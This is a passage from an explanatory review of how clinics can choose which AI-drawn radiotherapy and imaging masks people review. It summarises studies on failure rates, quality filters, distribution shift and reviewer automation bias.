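| 0.4 | 16.3% | 20.9% |
| 0.7 | 46.9% | 51.4% |

In the first dataset, the average Dice score was 0.49 with no human help. With a cut-off of 0.4, people drew boxes on about a sixth of the slices, which was well worth the effort because the score rose by 24%, to about 0.61. At 0.7, the results were not significantly different from those when people drew a box on every slice. The researchers recommend 0.7 because above it the workload rose steeply while accuracy hardly improved.

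The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it looks. The two test sets had only 19 and 30 patients, and the differences in Dice score compared with full human input were close to significant (p = 0.075 and 0.058). The "human" boxes were also simulated from the reference masks, so they were always in the right place. Kou and colleagues chose the cut-off by average accuracy after the repairs, without setting a quality standard or counting the failures among the slices that received no human input. A clinic could use their results to estimate how many slices a person would have to open, but it would need its own calibration and test cases to find out whether the other half were safe to leave unreviewed.

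## Failures that pass the cut-off

A cut-off that passes its local test will still accept some bad masks. The number depends on how often the software fails and whether the scoring method gives those failures low scores.

### How often masks fail outright

Temple and Rowbottom counted the worst failures of an older commercial product in 500 head and neck patients (*Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, 2024). They compared its masks of the brainstem, the lower jaw and the two parotid glands (the large salivary glands in front of the ears) with outlines staff had drawn by hand.

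To define a failure, the researchers ran the software on 50 trial patients whose outlines had gone through extra quality checks. They calculated the average and standard deviation of the Dice score for each organ, and counted a mask as a gross failure if its score was more than three standard deviations below that organ's average.

| Organ | Average Dice score | Failure limit | Failures in 500 patients | Failure rate |
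|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | 0.81 | 0.63 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Lower jaw | 0.91 | 0.85 | 11 | 2.2% |
| Left parotid | 0.76 | 0.58 | 7 | 1.4% |
| Right parotid | 0.74 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.8% |

Of the 2,000 masks, 44 fell below the limit. An expert inspected each one and found that the manual outline was wrong in 20 cases. That left 24 real failures, or 1.2% of the masks. If each failure was in a different patient, 4.8% of patients had one. These masks cover only four of the 22 structures the software can outline.

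A clinic couldn't have predicted this rate from the average scores. If Dice scores followed a bell curve, about 3 masks in 2,000 would lie more than three standard deviations below the average. The actual number was eight or nine times higher, which suggests that most gross failures have different causes from ordinary inaccuracy.

The limits also reflect this software's normal performance rather than what a patient needs. For example, a Dice score of 0.55 counted as a failure for the left parotid but not for the right. Temple and Rowbottom point out that the 1.2% excludes masks with smaller errors that still matter clinically.

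They also tried a distance measure, the 95th percentile of the Hausdorff distance, but calculated it slice by slice, using only slices that contained both outlines. In one patient, the AI's parotid mask stopped partway down the gland. The two outlines were close on the slices that had both, so the distance was 7.6 mm, far below the failure limit of 22.8 mm. The error showed up in the Dice score, which included the missing part. Any check that skips slices with no mask has the same weakness.

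Temple and Rowbottom argue that with so few gross failures, people shouldn't inspect every mask. Inspectors who rarely see an error may overlook one, and repeating the inspection would take a lot of time for a small gain. They prefer to concentrate on the masks most at risk, and think full inspection could end soon if accurate automatic checks are in place. Of the 24 failures, 22 had a visible explanation on the scan, which supports their argument. The low failure rate is weaker support because it leaves out subtler errors.

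In *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed a Chinese hospital that replaced its network for rectal cancer. The average failure rate, under a similar rule of three standard deviations, fell from 3.30% to 0.64% after the change. But the researchers compared the AI's masks with the final treatment outlines, which oncologists had edited from those same masks. Errors that the oncologists overlooked would not have counted, so the true rates may be higher.

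### What causes the failures

Unusual anatomy explained 15 of the 24 failures in the Liverpool study. In one patient, the jaw mask included a metal plate from earlier surgery. Streaks in the image from dental work caused four failures, including the shortened parotid. The patient's position caused three. One patient had rolled about 7 degrees to the side, and the software drew the brainstem much too short. Temple and Rowbottom found no explanation for the other two. They suspect that the training data, from 698 patients, had too few unusual cases.

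*Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* (2026) measured the effect of unusual cases by deliberately including many of them. Of its 69 patients, 39 had a pacemaker, a collapsed lung, an artificial hip, a gel spacer beside the prostate or a lot of gas in the rectum. Four reviewers graded each mask. A mask failed if at least two of them thought it needed complete redrawing or that the software had not recognised the organ.

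| Organ | Failure rate, typical patients | Failure rate, atypical patients |
|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 10% | 60% |
| Oesophagus | 16% | 40% |
| Seminal vesicles | 0% | 38% |
| Heart | 0% | 27% |
| Rectum | 0% | 17% |
| Prostate | 0% | 0% |

Across all 14 organs, about 3% of masks failed in typical patients and 16% in atypical ones. Accuracy varied with the type of abnormality. In the chest, the average Dice score was 0.86 in typical patients, 0.85 in those with a pacemaker and 0.78 in those with a collapsed lung. Reviewing every pacemaker patient's masks might therefore add work for little benefit, although the data included only five such patients, too few to be sure.

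The same study shows how a bad mask can hide a dose that is over the limit. The researchers calculated the dose to the bladder and rectum in 34 men's treatment plans twice, once with the manual outline and once with the AI's. Most of the disagreements were false alarms, in which the dose exceeded a limit when calculated with the AI's outline but not with the manual one. In one patient, the AI's outline of the rectum made the dose appear 4.25 gray too low and hid a real breach of the limit.

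Different products fail on different patients. *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the worst-scoring masks of the liver, stomach and kidneys in 111 patients. Two of the products outlined the stomach, and both often missed part of it when the patient had swallowed barium, a contrast agent that shows up white on CT. This happened in 10 of the 12 worst stomach masks from one product and 21 of the 25 from the other. A third product broke the kidneys into fragments in 25 of its 26 worst kidney masks, all from scans with contrast agent in the blood. For two of the others, most of the worst kidney masks scored low because the hospital's own staff had been inconsistent about whether to include the renal pelvis, where urine collects, and not because the software had made an error.

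A list of known weaknesses therefore applies to one product, and perhaps only to one version of it. The largest errors are also not always the most harmful. *Quantitative and automatic plan-of-the-day assessment to facilitate adaptive radiotherapy in cervical cancer* (2025) tested a program that outlines the anatomy before each session and then picks the best of several prepared plans. In a patient with an intrauterine device, which no training case had, the program failed to outline the target properly in two of five sessions, but neither failure led it to pick an unacceptable plan. Smaller errors in two other patients, one with calcified fibroids and one with gas and a backward-tilted uterus, led it to pick an unacceptable plan three times.

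### A filter that hardly beat chance

Gross failures are more worrying because they do not reliably receive low predicted scores. *AdaSwitch3D*, a breast MRI study from October 2026, shows how poorly these scores can identify such failures at a new hospital. The researchers used 1,231 scans from four public collections and treated each collection as a hospital. They trained a network on three collections and adapted it to the fourth in two ways. One version learned from five scans with expert masks. The other also learned from masks that an earlier network had drawn on unlabelled scans.

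A small model then chose between the two versions' masks for each patient. The filter flagged patients for whom this choice was uncertain or the two masks disagreed. The researchers set the cut-off to flag 20% of 40 calibration scans. They ran the experiment five times with different random selections of scans. Each run tested 80 scans, giving 400 results in total, though some patients appeared more than once.

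The filter flagged between 24% and 56% of the test scans, so a clinic that had planned for 20% would have had too few reviewers every time. It caught between 22% and 72% of the bad masks, which the study defined as those with a Dice score below 0.20. Of the 260 masks it accepted, 90 (35%) were bad, compared with 42% if the clinic had accepted everything. Only 77 of the 260 had a Dice score of 0.70 or more.

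Changing the cut-off didn't help much. When the filter flagged an average of 24% of scans, it caught 32% of the bad masks. At 48% it caught 58%, and at 72% it caught 72%. Flagging scans at random would catch, on average, the same share of bad masks as the share of scans flagged, so the filter was only slightly better than random selection at the first two cut-offs and no better at the third.

Most of the missed failures were errors that the two versions shared. The two versions' masks had a median Dice score of 0.84 with each other among the bad masks that the filter accepted, compared with 0.16 among those it flagged. Both masks were empty in 20 of the 90 missed cases, so a rule that sends every empty mask to a reviewer would have caught those 20 but not the other 70.

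This is an extreme case. The average Dice score was only 0.38, and five labelled scans are very few for adapting a network, as are 40 for setting a cut-off. The two versions came from the same original network, so they were likely to share mistakes. The researchers call the system an exploratory case study and say it isn't suitable for clinical triage. Its failure doesn't contradict the good results of larger ensembles in Zenk and colleagues' benchmark. But a hospital that adapts a network with a handful of its own scans and compares two closely related versions would take a similar risk.

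Mask accuracy was also a poor guide to how well the filter worked. The filter did worst in the repetition with the best masks, where it flagged 5 of 23 bad masks. The masks it accepted there had an average Dice score of 0.45, compared with 0.44 for those it flagged.

### When an overall target hides the worst errors

A filter can also meet its target while missing many of the errors that matter most. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) demonstrates this with RACE-Triage, a system that marks suspicious pixels within a mask for a reviewer instead of accepting or flagging the whole mask. The researchers used conformal risk control so that, on average, the system would leave at most 20% of an image's wrong pixels unmarked.

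The test images were photographs of skin lesions and ultrasound images of the breast. With one threshold for the whole image, the system met the target, leaving about 18% of the wrong pixels unmarked in both sets. But among wrong pixels more than five pixels from the AI's outline, it left 32% unmarked in the skin images and 36% in the ultrasound images. These distant errors include missed parts of a lesion and false lesions elsewhere in the image. A reviewer who checks the outline by following it may never look at those areas.

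Suppose an image has 900 wrong pixels near the outline and 100 far from it. If the system misses 15% of the near ones and 40% of the distant ones, it misses 135 + 40 = 175 of 1,000, or 17.5%. The system meets the overall target despite missing 40% of the distant errors, because most errors are small disagreements along the edge.

The researchers then set separate thresholds for the band around the outline and for the rest of the image. The share of distant errors left unmarked fell to 19% in the skin images and 21% in the ultrasound images. But reviewers had to look at more of each image, as the marked area grew from 9.8% to 11.4% in the skin images and from 15.1% to 20.0% in the ultrasound images. In one ultrasound image in twenty, it covered more than 38%.

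Separate thresholds caught more distant errors than simply marking more pixels would have. When the researchers marked the same number of pixels in each image but chose those with the highest predicted risk, the system still missed 28% of the distant errors in the skin images and 26% in the ultrasound images. Even with separate thresholds, most of a small lesion in one ultrasound image stayed unmarked because the network missed it completely and the system gave the area a low risk.

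A filter for whole masks can have the same problem if it uses one target for all organs. If most failures are slightly misplaced edges on large organs, the filter can meet its target by catching those and still accept most masks with a missing lobe. A clinic can check for this by counting gross failures separately from borderline ones and tolerating fewer gross ones.

### Why a cut-off may not work at another hospital

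Distribution shift, a difference between the calibration cases and the cases the system now processes, can make the predicted score unreliable. A scoring method learns or assumes a relationship between the software's output and how wrong that output is. That relationship can change on an unfamiliar scan, for instance when the network gives high probabilities to the wrong voxels. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), sending the most uncertain pixels to a person removed 45.6% of the errors on clean images. After the researchers added mild noise and blur, the average Dice score fell from 0.76 to 0.52, and the same approach removed only 7.9% of the errors.

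A shift in the mix of patients also breaks the statistical guarantee, even if the score works as well as before for each type of patient. Suppose 1% of accepted masks fail in typical patients and 10% in patients with implants or earlier surgery. If 5% of accepted masks come from the second group, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%, which is within a limit of 2%. If the hospital opens a clinic for complicated cases and that share rises to 20%, the rate becomes 2.8%, although neither the software nor the cut-off has changed.

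RACE-Triage lost its guarantee in this way when the researchers applied it, unchanged, to 200 skin images from another collection. The masks' average Dice score fell only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.86, but the share of distant errors left unmarked rose from 19% to 26%, above the 20% limit. A hospital that checked only average accuracy would have seen little reason for concern.

The researchers then reset the two thresholds using 100 of the new images and tested them on the other 100, repeating this for 100 random splits. The share of distant errors left unmarked fell back to 19% on average, but it was still above 20% in 41% of the splits, because the guarantee holds only on average.

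Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, ran a similar test on abdominal CT. They used thresholds to select the voxels in a mask, not the masks a person reviews, but the statistical problem is the same. A network labels a voxel as liver, for example, if its probability of being liver is above a threshold. For each of 12 organs, they used 236 scans from a public collection to set a threshold at which the network would miss no more than 10% of the organ's voxels on average. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to 163 scans from elsewhere.

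Seven of the 12 organs exceeded the limit on the new scans. The missed share rose from 6% to 30% for the duodenum and from 6% to 14% for the right kidney. The bladder, liver, stomach and both adrenal glands stayed within the limit, but the adrenal glands did so only because their threshold was zero, which labels every voxel in the scan as adrenal gland.

Surgery seems an obvious explanation, since many of the new patients had lost all or part of an organ. But the average missed share was 11.1% in patients without such surgery, 11.1% after partial removal and 12.2% after full removal. Excluding the surgical patients would therefore have solved very little. The researchers had no details of the scanners or protocols and couldn't identify the cause. (They measured only organs that were still present, so the test doesn't cover another risk after surgery, that the network outlines an organ the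 surgeon has removed.)

With 25 local scans, Adhikary and colleagues could restore the limit for the liver, spleen, stomach, bladder and both kidneys while keeping at least half of the labelled voxels correct. The pancreas needed about 40 scans and the oesophagus about 80. For the gallbladder, duodenum and adrenal glands, even 100 weren't enough. A method with a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average, needed just 10 to 15 scans for the six easier organs. But with 25 scans, it still missed more than 10% of the organ in up to 17% of cases, depending on the organ, and almost all of it in the worst ones.

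These numbers are too small for a clinic that wants to limit how often accepted masks fail. A rare failure gives information only when it occurs, unlike a missed share, which gives some information about every scan. A second hospital still needs its own test of at least 149 accepted masks to support a 2% limit on failures.

### Defences around the cut-off

The easiest defence is to check the scan before the software outlines anything. The scan file usually records the body part, the type of scan, the slice thickness and the patient's position, and a program can send anything outside the tested range to a person. This also guards against scans sent to the wrong software. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) lists such routing errors among common failures. When a lung tumour network received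 scans of patients with other diseases, it usually outlined something that looked like a tumour, with high confidence, instead of returning an empty mask.

The program, RF-Deep, catches these scans by examining the area around the supposed tumour. It passes the features that the segmentation network computed there to a simple classifier, which can learn from as few as 20 lung cancer scans and 20 others. The program also flags any scan in which the network finds no tumour. When a lung cancer scan was paired with a scan from a patient checked for a blood clot or Covid, the program gave the second scan the higher warning score in more than 93% of pairs. When the second scan showed kidney cancer or a healthy pancreas, it did so in more than 99%.

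RF-Deep needs the network's internal features, which a hospital may not be able to get from a commercial product. It also detects scans of the wrong kind rather than bad masks, so a lung cancer patient's scan can pass even if the tumour is badly outlined.

Exclusion rules cover patients whose scans are of the right kind but who have something the software handles badly. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends sending every case outside the validated range to a clinician, whatever its score. A clinic could start from published failures and then adjust the list to its own product:

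| Found in the records or on the scan | Masks to review | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Metal plate in the jaw | Lower jaw | Temple and Rowbottom |
| Barium in the stomach | Stomach, liver | Fan and colleagues |
| Stent or drain in the bile ducts | Liver | Fan and colleagues |
| Collapsed lung | Aorta, heart, oesophagus | *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* |
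| Artificial hip | All pelvic organs | *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* |
| Severe curvature of the spine | Kidneys, liver | *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* |
| Intrauterine device | Target volume | *Quantitative and automatic plan-of-the-day assessment to facilitate adaptive radiotherapy in cervical cancer* |
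| Patient on their back instead of face down | Target volume, bladder | Wang and colleagues |

Such rules can catch a large share of the failures but not all of them. If one patient in ten is atypical, and masks fail in about 3% of typical and 16% of atypical patients, then out of 1,000 masks, about 27 of the 900 from typical patients and 16 of the 100 from atypical patients would fail. Sending all the atypical patients to review would catch 16 of the 43 failures, or 37%, by reviewing a tenth of the masks. The other 27 would be caught only if the score flagged them. Rules that are too broad also add a lot of review work. Dental work caused four failures in Liverpool, but fillings are so common that a rule covering everyone who has them could send a large share of head and neck patients to review.

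A program can test whether a finished mask is anatomically plausible by counting its separate pieces, looking for missing slices, comparing its volume with a normal range and comparing the left organ with the right. These tests need no access to the segmentation network. Counting pieces would have flagged the 25 fragmented kidney masks. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* includes a spinal cord mask with a gap, which the same test would have flagged. In that study of 223 patients, the spinal cord had the most failures of any structure, with five.

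*Beyond Ground Truth* (2026) tested this kind of check on 500 dental images, using a score that combined the sharpness of the mask's edges, whether the mask was in one piece and whether its area was anatomically reasonable. This score had a correlation of 0.46 with the true Dice score. The network's own confidence had a correlation of −0.14, so it tended to be slightly higher for worse masks. A correlation of 0.46 is too weak to accept masks on this score alone, but the tests give a useful extra reason to flag one. They will flag some correct masks of unusual patients, such as someone with a single kidney, and miss errors with a believable shape. For example, the jaw mask that included a metal plate had the right length and could easily have passed.

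The clinic should apply all these rules before it chooses the cut-off, so that the calibration set contains only the kind of mask the cut-off will be applied to. Each hospital then needs its own calibration and test, and has to repeat them after a change of scanner, protocol or software version. Recalibration moves the cut-off but doesn't improve the score, so the new cut-off may still have to flag nearly every mask of an organ. In the breast MRI study, researchers who aimed to catch 90% of the bad masks ended up flagging 96% of all scans. In such cases, the clinic should keep full review for that organ until it has a better scoring method.

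## What human reviewers catch and miss

Both full and selective review rely on people to find and repair bad masks, but in the experiments so far, even experienced reviewers often left much of an error uncorrected.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or overlooking a problem because the machine gave no warning. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first information one receives, whether or not it comes from a machine. If an AI's bladder outline stops 10 mm short of the true edge, a reviewer who trusts the AI and approves the outline shows automation bias, while one who sees the error but moves the edge by only 3 mm shows anchoring.

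In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI improved their estimates overall, but they also abandoned correct first estimates after wrong AI advice, at a rate of about 7%. The researchers cite rates of 6% to 11% for other medical tasks.

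A common measure of anchoring is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the expert has given the AI's estimate a weight of 10/20 = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate. Giving the AI that much influence is reasonable when its advice is good, but it makes a correct first estimate worse when the advice is bad.

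Reviewers usually see the AI's outline before forming an estimate of their own. To measure anchoring, researchers need outlines with a known error so they can check how much of that error remains after review.

### How much of an error reviewers remove

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, ran such a test for bladder cancer at University Hospital Essen. In adaptive radiotherapy, staff scan the patient at each session and adjust the plan to that day's anatomy. Software stretches and bends the target outline from an earlier scan to fit the new one, guided by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum, and a physician corrects the result. The errors in this study therefore came from image-alignment software that relied partly on AI, not from a network that drew the target itself.

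The researchers used pairs of scans from the same session, one taken before replanning and one after. They screened 213 sessions from nine patients for places where two alignment programs put the target's edge more than 5 mm apart, and chose 13 such patches in ten sessions. Each patch was near a landmark, such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate, so the researchers could work out where the edge should be. Thirteen physicians then corrected the outlines with both scans side by side, without knowing which program had produced the outlines. Each physician saw every case three times over several weeks, once with each program's outline and once with an outline simply copied across.

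With 13 patches and 13 physicians, there were 169 pairs of outlines to compare. In 151 of them (89%), the outline that started further from the true edge was still further from it after correction. If the starting outline had made no difference, this would have happened in about half the pairs. The physicians moved the worse outline more than the better one in 119 pairs, but usually not far enough to make up the difference.

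Even tiny leftover errors could produce the count of 151 pairs, so the researchers also compared the size of each error before and after correction. On average, 70% of the error remained, so an edge 10 mm out of place would end up 7 mm out. The most thorough physician left 43% of the error, and the least thorough left essentially all of it. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left about 12 to 13 percentage points less of the error than the newest group, but those with over four years did no better than those with two to four.

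A consensus outline combining all 13 physicians' corrections still had 62% of the error, so adding reviewers who see the same wrong outline may help very little. Disagreement about the anatomy can't explain this result, because a physician who disagreed with the researchers about the true edge would have moved both outlines to the same place.

The researchers also calculated the dose to the parts of the target that the worse program's outline had left out. With a 3 mm safety margin around the uncorrected outline, 38% of these parts received less than 95% of the prescribed dose. After correction, the figure was 23% with a 3 mm margin, 15% with 5 mm and 8% (one of 13 parts) with 7 mm. The parts still missing after correction were small, with a median of 1.4% of the target, and the effect would shrink further if the errors fell in different places at each session. But widening the margin to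 allow for incomplete corrections also exposes more healthy tissue to radiation, which defeats part of the purpose of replanning each day.

This was a simulation at one hospital, and the researchers chose the patches because the errors there were large. The 70% figure therefore applies to serious local errors in a difficult target, not to typical AI outlines of healthy organs. On the rest of the target's surface, the two programs' outlines were typically 1.8 mm apart, and the physicians' corrections reduced that difference by about a quarter. Many of those differences may have been too small to be worth correcting.

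### Better agreement with lower accuracy

*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) compared AI outlines edited by doctors with outlines the same doctors drew unaided. Two oncologists, each with over ten years of experience, first outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand. Two months later, they edited a commercial AI product's outlines of the same patients without seeing their earlier work. A panel of three specialists drew the reference masks. The table gives average Dice scores against that reference for 25 patients.

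| | AI alone | First oncologist, by hand | First oncologist, edited AI | Second oncologist, by hand | Second oncologist, edited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Editing improved the AI's prostate masks, but both oncologists had drawn better ones by hand. For the bladder, where the AI's initial masks were good, the edited masks were at least as good as the manual ones. Review seems to work best on organs where the AI's masks need the least correction.

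The two oncologists also agreed much more closely when they edited. For the prostate, the average Dice score between them rose from 0.78 to 0.89, but both sets of masks had moved away from the reference. Two people who start from the same outline can agree because they leave the same errors in it, and a clinic that measured only consistency would have called the closer agreement an improvement.

As an alternative to automation bias, Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have thought the AI's outlines were good enough and that further edits would not change the treatment. When the researchers made new treatment plans for nine patients from each set of outlines, all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria. This gives the explanation some support, but the comparison appears to have judged each plan by the outlines used to make it, so it could miss a low dose to any part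 of the prostate those outlines left out. The researchers suggest interviewing clinicians after they contour to distinguish deliberate choices from bias.

An earlier blinded test by Casati, Piffer and colleagues (*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas-based segmentation tool*, 2022) found no bias. It used an older kind of program, which builds an outline from the masks of similar past patients. Editing the program's outlines of the male pelvis took 45% less time than drawing by hand. Four oncologists then judged 96 pairs of outlines, one drawn by hand and one edited, without knowing which was which or who had made them. They accepted both outlines in 81 pairs, neither in 3, only the edited one in 8 and only the manual one in 4. The difference between 8 and 4 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

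The verdicts differed in only 12 pairs, so the test could have missed a moderate bias, as the researchers acknowledge. It also measured whether oncologists found an outline acceptable, not how far it was from the true edge. Oncologists who tolerate an error while editing will probably also accept it when judging an outline.

### Errors inserted on purpose

Researchers can plant errors to measure what reviewers catch, but few have done this with masks. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, tested a program that contours and plans radiotherapy for clinics with few resources. They deleted ten slices from the target outline of a patient with cervical cancer and one whole side of the target in another case. Medical physicists had to review and approve the outlines without being told to expect errors.

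The first physicist found one of the two errors. The team then discovered and fixed a software fault that hid warnings about edited outlines, and started again with five patients and only one error, the missing slices. None of the remaining physicists noticed them, yet they rated their confidence in using the program at 4 out of 5.

This shows that a clinic can have a formal review step that catches nothing, but it is weak evidence about oncologists, who know the target better. The physicists said that judging targets wasn't normally their job and that they didn't feel comfortable questioning a physician's decisions. Many treated approval as a step needed to move the plan along, and they had to read a very long PDF instead of using their planning software.

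*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same program, tested five physicists on 20 prostate plans, 4 of which had a deliberately wrong safety margin around the target. Two of the physicists missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but accepted only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct plans. A reviewer who objects to nearly everything catches every error but gives the clinic little help in telling good outlines from bad ones. An experiment on reviewers should therefore include correct cases and count the false alarms.

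Planted errors have also had a large effect in diagnosis. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

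Other research suggests that automation bias is less of a problem in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and no bias in four. Many of the nine used paid online volunteers or tasks outside the participants' field. The four that found no bias all gave experts a task from their own work. Some studies did find bias under those conditions, but their evidence was much weaker. However, the physicians in Essen were also experts doing a familiar task, and they left most of the error in place.

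Reviewers may also check less carefully as they get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. The rejection rate alone doesn't show whether they had learned when the AI was right or had stopped looking as hard.

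### Showing reviewers where the AI is unsure

Baroudi and colleagues list showing users the AI's uncertainty as one remedy for automation bias. A predicted quality score or a map of doubtful areas could direct reviewers' attention to the places most likely to be wrong, but it could also lead them to ignore the rest.

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, tested a map with four experienced oncologists. The oncologists edited AI outlines of the prostate and rectum in 35 patients. At least four weeks later they edited the same outlines again, this time with a coloured map showing where ten versions of the network disagreed. Three of the four worked faster with the map, by 14% to 33%. (The fourth only estimated the time.)

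For the prostate, the map's main effect was in the areas where the networks agreed, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels. The researchers had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain areas. For the rectum there was no clear pattern. In one patient, an oncologist changed the AI's prostate mask much less when the map was shown. The edited mask had a Dice score of 0.98 with the original, compared with 0.91 when there was no map.

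The researchers didn't compare the edited masks with an independent reference, so it's unclear whether this was an improvement. The AI's outlines were already good, so many of the edits the oncologists no longer made may have been unnecessary. The oncologists also saw every case first without the map and then with it, so practice could explain some of the extra speed.

An error that all the networks share, such as the additional kidney in Zenk and colleagues' benchmark, is dangerous because the map would mark it as safe. One oncologist in the Swedish study warned that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured area. If a clinic shows a map, it would be safer for reviewers to check the outline first without it, then again with it.

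A single score for the whole mask carries a similar risk. If staff review every mask but see a reassuring green label on most, they may barely look at the green ones. The clinic would then be running selective review without having chosen or tested a cut-off for it. Reviewers can also ignore a cue. Court and colleagues put "NonStandardMargin" in the names of some wrongly expanded targets, and detection didn't improve.

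### Full and selective review compared

The case for checking every mask is weaker if reviewers miss many bad ones, because the clinic then loses less by leaving some unopened. Temple and Rowbottom argue that rare errors are easy to overlook in a long series of good masks. But missed errors also weaken the case for filters that flag masks for review, because a flagged mask is only safe if the reviewer finds the error and repairs it fully.

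In an invented example comparing these two effects, 20 of 1,000 masks are bad. A filter flags 200 masks, including 16 of the bad ones, and accepts the other 800. A bad mask counts as "caught" if it meets the quality standard after review, so an error that the reviewer notices but only partly corrects may still count as missed.

| | Masks a person opens | Bad masks nobody opens | Bad masks reviewers miss | Bad masks left |
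|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, reviewers catch 70% | 1,000 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Selective review, reviewers catch 70% | 200 | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| Selective review, reviewers catch 90% | 200 | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

If reviewers are no better at checking flagged masks than at checking all masks, selective review leaves nearly 50% more bad masks. It becomes slightly safer than full review if they catch 90% of the bad masks among those flagged. In general, selective review leaves fewer bad masks when

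share of bad masks flagged × share of those caught > share caught under full review

Here the filter flags 80% of the bad masks. If reviewers catch 70% of bad masks under full review, they have to catch more than 0.70 / 0.80 = 87.5% of the flagged ones for selective review to do better. If they catch more than 80% under full review, selective review with this filter could not match that rate, even if reviewers caught every bad mask it flagged.

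Reviewers might well do better on flagged masks. In the example, one flagged mask in 12 or 13 is bad, compared with one in 50 under full review, and reviewers know that each was flagged for a reason. They could also spend five times as long on each mask for the same total effort. The clinic would then save no staff time, so it has to decide how much of the potential saving to spend on longer reviews. However, 184 of the 200 flagged masks are good, and reviewers who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss them. Guberina and colleagues allowed an average of ten minutes per case and still found that most of the error remained, so extra time alone may not be enough.

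If reviewers catch 70% of the bad masks they see, 4.8 of the 200 flagged masks are still bad after review (2.4%), compared with 4 of the 800 accepted without review (0.5%). A reviewed mask is then almost five times as likely to be bad as an unreviewed one. A clinic that audits only its unreviewed masks would miss more than half of the remaining failures.

### Designing the review

Checklists have the best experimental support, although the evidence concerns treatment plans rather than masks. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists reviewed automatically generated plans, half of which contained a planted error. They found 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one. All of them worked without the checklist first, so practice could explain some of the gain. They also complained about the checklist's length,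 and the researchers cut it from 90 items to 18.

The team then tested the short version on 14 trainees, randomly assigned to work with or without it. The trainees found 70% of the errors with the checklist and 53% without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Participants reported that the checklist didn't make reviews longer. The checklist helped little when reviewers couldn't recognise an error. None of the trainees without the checklist noticed that the target didn't match the prescription, and only 17% of those with it did. Among the experienced physicists, the checklist raised detection of the same error from 50% to 100%.

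A checklist for masks should be short and list the errors the software is known to make. For an organ at risk, it could include checks of whether the top and bottom slices are correct, whether any slice is missing, whether left and right are swapped, and whether the edge facing the target follows the anatomy. It should also include a search beyond the outline for missed or extra pieces.

To reduce anchoring, reviewers can draw their own outline before they see the AI's mask. No study described here tested this directly for masks, but the oncologists in Arjmandi and colleagues' study were more accurate when they drew the prostate by hand than when they edited the AI's outline. Drawing the whole organ would lose the time that AI saves. A reasonable compromise is to hide the AI's mask, mark the upper and lower limits of the organ and draw the edge nearest the target on a few slices, then reveal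 the mask and compare. When a flagged mask shows an organ with unclear edges, deleting the outline and starting again may be better than correcting it. A second reviewer should also draw independently, because people who correct the same outline tend to leave the same errors.

Reviewers also need protected time. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, time pressure didn't change how often experts followed wrong advice, but it made the resulting errors larger and gave the AI more influence over their answers. Distractions can also lead reviewers to approve errors they have already spotted. In the 2023 hazard test, five radiation therapists checked CT scans with planted errors. One pointed out every error aloud but was distracted by the surroundings and approved all the scans anyway.

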